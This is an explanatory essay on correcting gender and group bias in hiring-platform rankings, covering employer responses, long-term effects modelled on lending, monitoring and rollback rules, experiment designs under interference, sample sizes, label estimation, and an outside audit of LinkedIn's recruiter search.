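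Defenders of a correction can reply that the men lose only an unearned advantage. This is true in the example list if the ranker scores every woman .035 too low. An accurate ranking would then put the six men 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. DetGreedy puts them 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th, 7th and 9th. No man ranks lower than he would with accurate scores, and two still rank higher.

The reply is weaker when nobody gains, because the loss then only ends an unearned advantage. But where people compete, one group's loss can help another. If men get fewer messages about a job and women get the same number as before, women make up a larger share of the people the recruiter talks to, so their chances of getting the job may rise. The same loss of attention can therefore be levelling down in messages and still transfer job opportunities from men to women.

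### What employers do with a corrected list

A correction changes how visible candidates are to employers, who then decide whom to contact or hire. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju studied these decisions in 2021 with a large simulation of online hiring based on data from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs and household help. Fairer rankings generally led participants to select more people from the under-represented group. The effect depended on the kind of job and the candidates' profiles, so employers' own preferences could offset part of the correction.

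In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the ranking from that of the reader more carefully. They wrote 200 profiles for ten jobs, half with European names and half with names from countries such as Morocco, India and Nigeria. The two halves had the same spread of qualifications. They then hired 142 people online, all based in Europe, to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20.

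Each participant saw three kinds of list. One sorted candidates by independent ratings of their fitness for the job. The other two merged separate lists of European and non-European candidates, with each place filled from the European list 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. The table shows how far the shortlisting rate for non-European candidates fell below the European rate.

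| List | All conditions | Conditions where rank mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Europeans | 22% lower | 41% lower |
| Sorted by fitness | 12% lower | 19% lower |
| Favours non-Europeans | 1% lower | 2% lower |

The middle row is the most important for a platform that equalises exposure, because the list sorted by fitness already gave the two groups almost equal exposure and non-European candidates still did worse. In the last row, a strong boost in exposure only brought them level. Fabris and colleagues' explanation is that participants probably looked closely only at candidates who seemed promising, and that an unfamiliar name counted against a candidate even near the top.

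A platform could strengthen the correction until shortlists are equal, but that would push more European candidates down to compensate for recruiters' prejudice. Reducing the importance of rank may harm them less. In the conditions where rank mattered least, European candidates had only a 4% advantage even on the list that favoured them. Showing full profiles instead of summaries raised the chance that a participant chose someone from the lower half of the list from 22% to 27%. That chance varied more by type of job, from 18% for jobs such as software development to 31% for jobs whose applicants were all about equally suitable, such as warehouse work. A correction is therefore likely to help the people it moves up, and harm those it moves down, most in specialised jobs.

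The benefits were also uneven within the non-European group. Half of its members were long-term residents who had worked and studied in Europe, and the other half were recent migrants with foreign employers and schools. Averaged over all three lists, participants shortlisted the long-term residents 18% of the time, about as often as Europeans (17%), but the recent migrants 12% of the time. The migrants' profiles also described equivalent experience in less common words, which was enough to lower their fitness ratings by 7% even with names and organisations hidden. The lists that merged Europeans and non-Europeans ranked each group's members by those ratings, so a boost for non-Europeans helped recent migrants less than long-term residents. A platform that counted everyone with a non-European name as one group could meet its target mostly with long-term residents, who needed the least help.

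In interviews with 12 experienced recruiters, four said they looked for candidates who already lived near the job, partly because they thought relocation risky and expensive. One said that people from outside the EU may be less demanding about their rights, so being shortlisted is not always a sign of fair treatment.

The main experiment used online workers instead of recruiters, short invented profiles, and far stronger boosts than DetGreedy's. It is good evidence that equal exposure does not guarantee equal shortlisting, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is in real hiring.

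### Effects that appear later

A correction can also change how candidates do in future. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with a bank that lends to people according to their credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. For each group, they calculate

change in average score = sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score × chance of getting a loan × expected change from a loan)

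Suppose repaying adds 1 point and defaulting takes away 2. A loan then helps a borrower on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only when the chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have 75%, 20 have 60% and 40 have 30%. If the bank lends to the safest borrowers first, the group's scores change like this:

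| Loans to the group | Total change in scores | Compared with the bank's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +14 | The bank's own choice |
| 40 | +19 | Better |
| 60 | +15 | Slightly better |
| 70 | +4 | Worse |
| 80 | -7 | Much worse, and scores fall overall |

A correction that raised lending from 20 people to 40 would help the group, because the bank had been refusing people who would have benefited. Raising it to 70 would cause what Liu and colleagues call relative harm, leaving the group worse off than it would be without the correction. Raising it to 80 would cause active harm, leaving the group worse off than before anyone borrowed.

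Liu and colleagues prove that two common fairness rules can lead to any of these results. The first gives both groups loans at the same rate, and the second does so only among people who would repay. In some cases only the first rule lowers a group's average score. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, because a loan risky enough to hurt the borrower on average is also a bad loan for the bank. Their tests on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

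A correction is more likely to help if the bank has underestimated the group. If everyone in the example were 5 percentage points more likely to repay than the bank thinks, 80 loans would raise the group's total by 5 points instead of lowering it by 7. That would still be less than the 17 points from the bank's own 20 loans, but it would not be active harm. This supports the repair argument, because bias in the scores makes a correction both more justified and less likely to harm the group.

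In hiring, a correction can harm a woman it moves up the ranking if she gets a job she can't do and loses it, because her next application may then be weaker than if she had never been hired. If she moves up to fifth place and isn't hired, the higher ranking is unlikely to hurt her. The risk is small when a re-ranker moves someone past rivals who scored slightly higher, and larger when its target for a group is far above that group's share of the qualified pool.

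Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round of lending and assumes that people who don't get loans stay as they were. That may be reasonable for credit, but job seekers often lose skills and confidence the longer they go without work. The model can be extended to include harm from rejection. In hiring, this would strengthen the case for helping people whom a biased ranker has repeatedly passed over, but it would also mean that the men who move down could suffer lasting harm.

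Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, this would mean 40 loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that, given suitable data, keeps the chance of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. A hiring platform would need to know how people fared after they were hired, which few platforms can record. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the mix of applicants shifts with the economy and with who chooses to apply, so a correction that helped a group at first may later harm it.

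## How to monitor a corrected ranking

A correction can harm people its designers never considered, and one that works at launch may stop working as the candidate pool changes. A platform needs to keep measuring to detect these problems, and it has to do much of the preparation before any recruiter sees a corrected list.

### Keep both rankings

For every search, the platform should store the order the recruiter saw and the order the ranker would have produced without the correction. This is easy with a re-ranker such as DetGreedy, because the uncorrected order already exists when re-ranking starts. Some systems, such as LinkedIn's recruiter search in 2018, score people in two rounds and drop some after the first. In these systems, a correction in the first round changes who reaches the second, so the uncorrected record has to start there, at the first round, or it will omit the people the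 correction pushed out.

The platform can calculate each candidate's change in exposure without an experiment by comparing the rankings with and without the correction. This comparison does not show how recruiters would have responded to the list they didn't see. To learn that, the platform can switch the correction off in a small random share of searches, such as 5%, and accept that the disparity continues in those searches.

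The record should also include the search terms, filters, model version, target and source of the group labels. Barcelona's employment agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts chose for a vacancy, or of why they included or excluded anyone. Galdón-Clavell lists the lack of records among the agency's main risks, because nobody could review the analysts' decisions or compare them across vacancies.

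### Measure each stage for each group

The platform should track contacts, replies, interviews and hires as well as exposure, because employers can still pass over the people a correction moves up. It should do this for every group and for combinations of groups that have enough members. It may have to arrange in advance for employers to report these outcomes. Barcelona's employers did not report what happened after shortlisting, so the audit could only track shortlisting rates by gender from year to year.

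A group's share of recruiter contacts can mislead if it is reported without the counts. Suppose men get 75 contacts a month and women get 25. If women's contacts rise to 40 and men's stay at 75, women's share rises to 35%. If men's contacts fall to 45 and women's stay at 25, women's share rises to 36%, even though women get no more contacts than before.

Correcting a ranking can also bring people unwanted attention. LinkedIn found that its "People Also Viewed" list, which suggests similar profiles, was underrating women. Before correcting it for everyone, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tested whether women would receive more unwanted approaches. In the test, women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%. Reports of unwanted requests hardly changed, from 4.7 to 4.6 per 100,000. These are rates, so if women received more requests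 in total, the number of unwanted ones could still have risen.

An auditor can also check whether the ranking still differs by group among people with similar qualifications. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this, called CONDOR, that uses only candidates' job-relevant features, their group labels and the final order. It removes the part of the order that the features explain, then measures how strongly the remainder is associated with group. The result depends on which features the auditor counts as job-relevant. If the auditor includes employment gaps, the test will treat a penalty for parental leave as legitimate.

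### Log who moves and how far

In the example list, DetGreedy moves five of the ten candidates by one or two places each. A group average would hide most of these changes, so the platform should report the largest drops, the number of people who fall off the first page, and each person's total change in exposure over time. The total matters because a man loses little by dropping two places once, but a man whose score is just above those of the women the re-ranker moves up may drop that far in every search for his occupation.

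The platform can also use the log to find wrong labels, such as the one that moved the woman who scores .89 from fifth to seventh. A drop in a woman's rank after a correction for women is a clear warning, but the platform can see it only if the log records her sex correctly. The platform therefore needs self-reported labels from volunteers for this check, separate from the labels that the re-ranker uses.

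### Set limits and a rollback rule before launch

The platform should choose its measures and limits before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a measure that looks good. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* pairs each of its nine ranking measures with a significance test and a confidence interval, then sorts the results into pass, investigate or fail, with cut-offs based on the four-fifths rule. Its test profiles include both qualified and unqualified people, so the tests can detect when an unqualified person rises in the ranking as well as when a qualified person falls.

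Suppose a platform decides that a correction may lower men's contact rate by at most one percentage point. It could use the confidence interval like this:

| Measured fall in men's contact rate | Interval | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2 to 0.8 | Continue |
| 0.8 points | 0.4 to 1.2 | Investigate |
| 1.6 points | 1.2 to 2.0 | Roll back |

A rollback rule has to specify what replaces the correction. Returning to the uncorrected ranker restores the original disparity, so a smaller correction or the last version that passed its checks may be better. The rule should also give a named person the authority to roll back without approval from the team that built the correction.

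The platform should repeat the checks after every retraining, after any large change in the pool, and on a fixed schedule in between. If women fall from 40% to 30% of the people who match a search, a fixed 40% target becomes too high even if the code hasn't changed. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also call for periodic re-evaluation, including of whether a method without demographic data would now work. In the EU, the platform may need to find new volunteers for each check because of duties to delete sensitive data.

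### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

An A/B test gives one random group the new version and another the old version, then compares them. The comparison is reliable only if what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else, which isn't true in a ranking because candidates compete for the same places.

LinkedIn randomised recruiters when it tested DetGreedy. This measures effects on recruiters well, because each recruiter saw only one version, but a candidate could appear in front of both groups. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, explain that a candidate's results depend on which version each of her potential viewers receives. The platform can still compare the contacts women get from each group of recruiters, but it cannot tell from this how women would fare if every recruiter had the corrected list. For example,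 a woman who gets twice as many messages may answer a smaller share of them, and a woman hired through a corrected search is no longer available in the uncorrected ones.

Randomising candidates causes a different error. Suppose the platform tests a bonus of .035 by tossing a coin to decide which of the two highest-scoring women in the example list receives it.

| Who gets the bonus | Rank of the woman who scores .89 | Rank of the woman who scores .87 |
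|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 7 |
| Only the woman who scores .89 | 3 | 7 |
| Only the woman who scores .87 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

Averaged over the two outcomes of the coin toss, the woman with the bonus has .121 more exposure than the woman without it. Giving the bonus to both raises their average exposure by .083. The test overstates the gain by nearly half, partly because one woman sometimes moves up by pushing the other down. It also doesn't measure the men's total loss of exposure, which equals the women's total gain.

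Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their test. The same woman could have a corrected score in some members' lists and an uncorrected one in others, so they call their figures on acceptances, replies and reports a reasonable heuristic.

### Designs that help

Nandy and colleagues' method, UniCoRn, tries to give each candidate the rank they would have if everyone were using their assigned version:

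1. Assign each candidate at random to the old or the new ranker.
2. In each search, rank all the candidates with the old ranker, then again with the new one.
3. Give each candidate the rank from their own ranker, and sort the list by those numbers. Break ties at random.

In the example list, suppose the woman who scores .89 and the man who scores .90 are assigned to DetGreedy, and the other candidates who would move are assigned to the original order. DetGreedy ranks the woman third, but the original order ranks a man third, so the two take third and fourth place in random order. Two men tie for sixth and take fifth and sixth place, also in random order. Nobody is more than one place from their intended rank. Over many searches, the platform can compare contacts for the women assigned to each version, and do the same for the men.

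Scoring everyone twice takes extra computing power, though a re-ranker can reuse the original scores. UniCoRn also has a setting that leaves some candidates in the old group out of the mixing, which takes less computing power but is less accurate. LinkedIn has used UniCoRn for connection recommendations to tens of millions of members. UniCoRn can't measure how recruiters would respond to an entirely corrected list, because each list contains people from both versions.

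Other designs suit other questions:

| Design | How it works | Main problem in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | A whole market, such as nurses in one city, gets one version | Few markets, and people move between them |
| Switchback | A market alternates between versions, for example by week | Hiring takes months, so the periods overlap |
| Two-sided isolation | Each version has its own recruiters and its own candidates | Smaller pools change the results |
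| Interleaving | One list mixes picks from both rankers | Measures what recruiters prefer, not what happens to candidates |

Two-sided isolation removes competition between the versions, but the smaller candidate pools can themselves change the results. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap by running the same policy in every test cell, so any difference came from the design. In a cell with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70% to 10% lowered the time they spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a cell with only 2% of creators and viewers, the drop was 29.8%. Recruiter searches have much smaller pools. If 300 people match a search and 30 of them belong to a minority, a 10% cell will contain about 30 matches, including about three minority candidates.

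Interleaving is fast but a poor fit for a re-ranker. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compares 29 interleaving tests with A/B tests and finds that the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. One disagreement involved a ranker that optimised the set of results as a whole. Guests preferred the old ranker's listings in the interleaving test, but bookings did not change in the A/B test. DetGreedy also works on the list as a whole, so an interleaving test could reject it for the same reason.

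*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) proposes randomising both users and items, so that different groups of users see different items prioritised. The method assumes that one user's choice does not affect what is available to others. This is false when the items are job candidates, because a candidate can usually take only one job.

*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compared six designs in simulations and found that none was always best. Ordinary randomisation of users worked best when users hardly affected each other, clusters when users shared the same exposure, and switchbacks when effects carried over in time. For a hiring platform, UniCoRn seems the best choice for measuring contacts. Clusters seem best for measuring hires, where the main concern is that a hired candidate leaves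 the whole market.

### How many people a test needs

A common rule gives the number of group members needed in each arm of a test:

number per arm = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference the platform wants to detect. The 16 comes from testing at the 5% significance level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the platform wants to detect a fall in contact rate from 10% to 9%, p is .095 and d is .01, so each arm needs about 13,800 members of the group. If the group makes up 2% of candidates, each arm needs about 690,000 candidates.

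| Contact rate falls from 10% to | Group members per arm | Candidates per arm if the group is 2% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 13,800 | 690,000 |
| 8% | 3,300 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 440 | 22,000 |

Real tests need somewhat more data, because candidates in the same search are not independent. Most platforms will therefore be able to detect only a large fall in contacts for a small group. Changes in exposure are much easier to measure because the platform has both the original and the corrected order for every search, so the exposure log may be the best early warning for small groups.

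### False alarms and groups that are too small

A platform that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong, assuming the tests are independent. If it tests one group every week, using only that week's data, the chance over a year is 93%. Testing the 20 groups at the 0.25% level lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but detecting a fall from 10% to 9% then requires a sample of about 26,000 instead of 13,800.

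A false-discovery-rate correction limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any false alarm. Another option is to retest after a first alarm and act only if it recurs in fresh data. If there is no real problem, two independent tests at the 5% level would both raise an alarm only 0.25% of the time.

Ordinary variation between training runs can also look like harm. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited yes-or-no models trained on American census survey data. In cases where one type of correction narrowed the gap by race or sex but harmed some combination of the two, the worst-off combination changed 73.4% of the time. It also changed 58.4% of the time between two uncorrected runs that differed only in their random seed, which affects both the data sampled and the training.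 Tomar recommends publishing this kind of baseline beside each figure. A ranking platform could do this by retraining its uncorrected model twice and reporting how much each group's results change.

When an employer makes few hires, a group's share of them varies by chance. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) simulates employers that each make about 50 hires. Even with no bias, a group's share of an employer's hires typically differed from its expected share by about 15%. A platform that judged each employer separately would wrongly accuse many of them of bias.

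Sometimes a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant, because even the largest possible gap could plausibly be due to chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this the "no-power" zone in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. For example, if recruiters contact 10% of candidates but no one from a particular group, the gap is significant only if that group has at least 35 members.

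Ferrara and colleagues use a standard test when every count is at least 30 and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method starts by treating all contact rates as equally likely, then updates on the data and reports a range for the true rate. For a group of 20 people with no contacts, the range is 0.1% to 16%. This includes 10%, so the platform can't tell from the data whether recruiters are neglecting the group or treating it equally, and it should report that.

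An organization can collect data for longer, but a group with 200 new candidates in each arm every month would need almost six years to reach 13,800 per arm. Combining the group with similar ones is faster but may hide a gap between them. For very small groups, reading each case is more useful than a statistical test. Staff can examine every large drop in the log, check whether the label was right, and ask members of the group about their experience. These reviews don't estimate a rate, but they can find faults worth fixing.

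### Measuring when labels are missing

A platform without group labels could guess them with a classifier and count the results, but the errors may not cancel out. Take the earlier pool of 1,000 candidates, 50 of them Asian, and a tool that correctly identifies 80% of Asian candidates but also labels 5% of the others as Asian. It labels 8.75% of the pool as Asian, when the true figure is 5%. If the platform knows the tool's error rates, it can correct the count:

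true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (.0875 − .05) / (.80 − .05), or 5%. Nobody has to decide which individuals are Asian.

The classifier's error rates vary between searches, so it may work well on the whole membership and badly on the people who match a particular search. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run the same search on a separate set of people whose labels are known and estimate the correction from the top results there. Their best version, KDEy, compares the whole distribution of the classifier's confidence scores instead of using two error rates.

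They tested it on Wikipedia articles with 97 search queries, partly because no hiring dataset was as large and public. With 10,000 labelled articles and only two groups, KDEy's average error in a measure of ranking fairness was .011 for gender, compared with .014 for simple counting, which was not a significant difference. With several groups, KDEy was significantly more accurate than counting for every attribute they tested. A simpler correction that also used the classifier's probabilities sometimes did worse than counting. Its error for location with two groups was .043, compared with .013 for counting, so a platform shouldn't assume that every correction improves on simple counting.

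The method also requires that people with known labels resemble the rest of their group. If those who answer a survey have more typical names for their group than those who decline, the estimated error rates will be too low. The test did not cover this problem because it used Wikipedia articles rather than people who could decline to answer.

For this reason the platform should report ranges. If the tool in the example might identify 75% to 85% of Asian candidates and mislabel 4% to 6% of the others, the corrected share is between 3.5% and 6.7%. When labels are missing, the platform can work out the widest possible range. Suppose 20% of the people in the top places have no label, and 30% of the rest are women. The true share of women is between 24%, if none of the unlabelled people are women, and 44%, if they all are. Against a target of 40%, Skew@k lies between -0.51 and +0.10. With a single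 figure, readers could miss that women might be over-represented.

Uncorrected label errors are most likely to hide a problem when samples are small or the skew is slight, as Imana and colleagues found in simulated audits of advertising.

### An outside audit of LinkedIn

Behzad and colleagues tested LinkedIn's recruiter search without the company's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that costs $170 a month, and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates across 78 searches. Some searches used ordinary job titles, and others came from real job advertisements. They repeated many of the searches on five days. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these labels matched the researchers' judgement 95% of the time.

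Women were under-represented near the top in nearly every search based on an advertisement. The gap was largest in the first 25 places and had mostly closed by about the 75th. For a stricter comparison, the researchers used the 12 searches with almost complete lists. LinkedIn had published an average MinSkew of -0.011 for its corrected rankings, meaning the worse-off gender had about 99% of its target share. The audit's figures were significantly worse at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places, and the worse-off gender was consistently women.

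The researchers also measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top k on the first day who are no longer there on a later day. At both the top 25 and the top 50, women's churn was about .07 higher than men's, or roughly one extra departure for every 14 women in those places. A recruiter who repeats a search after two days is less likely to find the same women again than the same men, which a single day's ranking would not show. Higher churn is not always bad, since it can let more women appear at the top over a week. The researchers also could not tell whether people left because they had found jobs or because the ranking had changed. A platform can use its own logs to check how many different people from each group appear, how long they stay and why they leave.

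Several explanations other than a failed correction could account for the gap.

Rounding can explain part of a shortfall near the top of a ranking. If the target for women is 30%, the top 25 should contain 7.5 women. DetGreedy allows seven, a skew of -0.07, which is already worse than LinkedIn's figure of -0.011. That figure was for the top 100, where rounding matters much less, so it is a harsh standard for the top 25. But the researchers also subtracted the part of the skew that rounding makes unavoidable, and women still fell well short near the top. The result for the top 100 was significant too.

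If LinkedIn's gender labels differ from the researchers', a list could meet its target by LinkedIn's count but miss it by theirs. Random differences would favor women in some searches and men in others, so they do not easily explain a gap that consistently disadvantages women. Errors in one direction could explain it. For example, if LinkedIn's software often mistakes men for women, men will take places meant for women.

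Restricted access is harder to rule out. Recruiter Lite hides the details of people too distant from the account holder's network, so the audit had to skip them. The 12 stricter searches were missing less than 1% of candidates, which makes this an unlikely cause, though a few hidden women at the very top could still affect a top 25. The restriction also limits how far the results apply, because searches with complete lists may not be typical. If LinkedIn applies a different correction in its full product, the audit could not have detected it.

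The system may also have changed between LinkedIn's test, published in 2019, and the searches, which took place from December 2024 onwards. By 2023, the company's default standard for recruiter search was predictive parity, which does not require the top places to reflect the mix of candidates who match the search. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues did not say whether DetGreedy was still running. If LinkedIn had dropped it, a gap at the top could result from a deliberate policy.

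Behzad and colleagues think some correction by group probably remains, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, because a group's share of any ranking reaches its share of the pool by the last place, and six of the eight searches with the most complete lists had fewer than 200 candidates. The sudden changes in skew at 25, 50 and 75 places, where each page ends, are more suggestive. DetGreedy treats every rank the same way, so these changes may come from another process that works page by page.

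The audit is good evidence that, in these searches, women did not get the representation that LinkedIn had reported, but it is weaker evidence about why. A more direct test of whether DetGreedy was running would be to count how often women fall below its rounded-down minimum at each rank, since DetGreedy would not allow this if it used the same labels as the audit. LinkedIn could settle the question by publishing women's monthly skew before and after any re-ranking.
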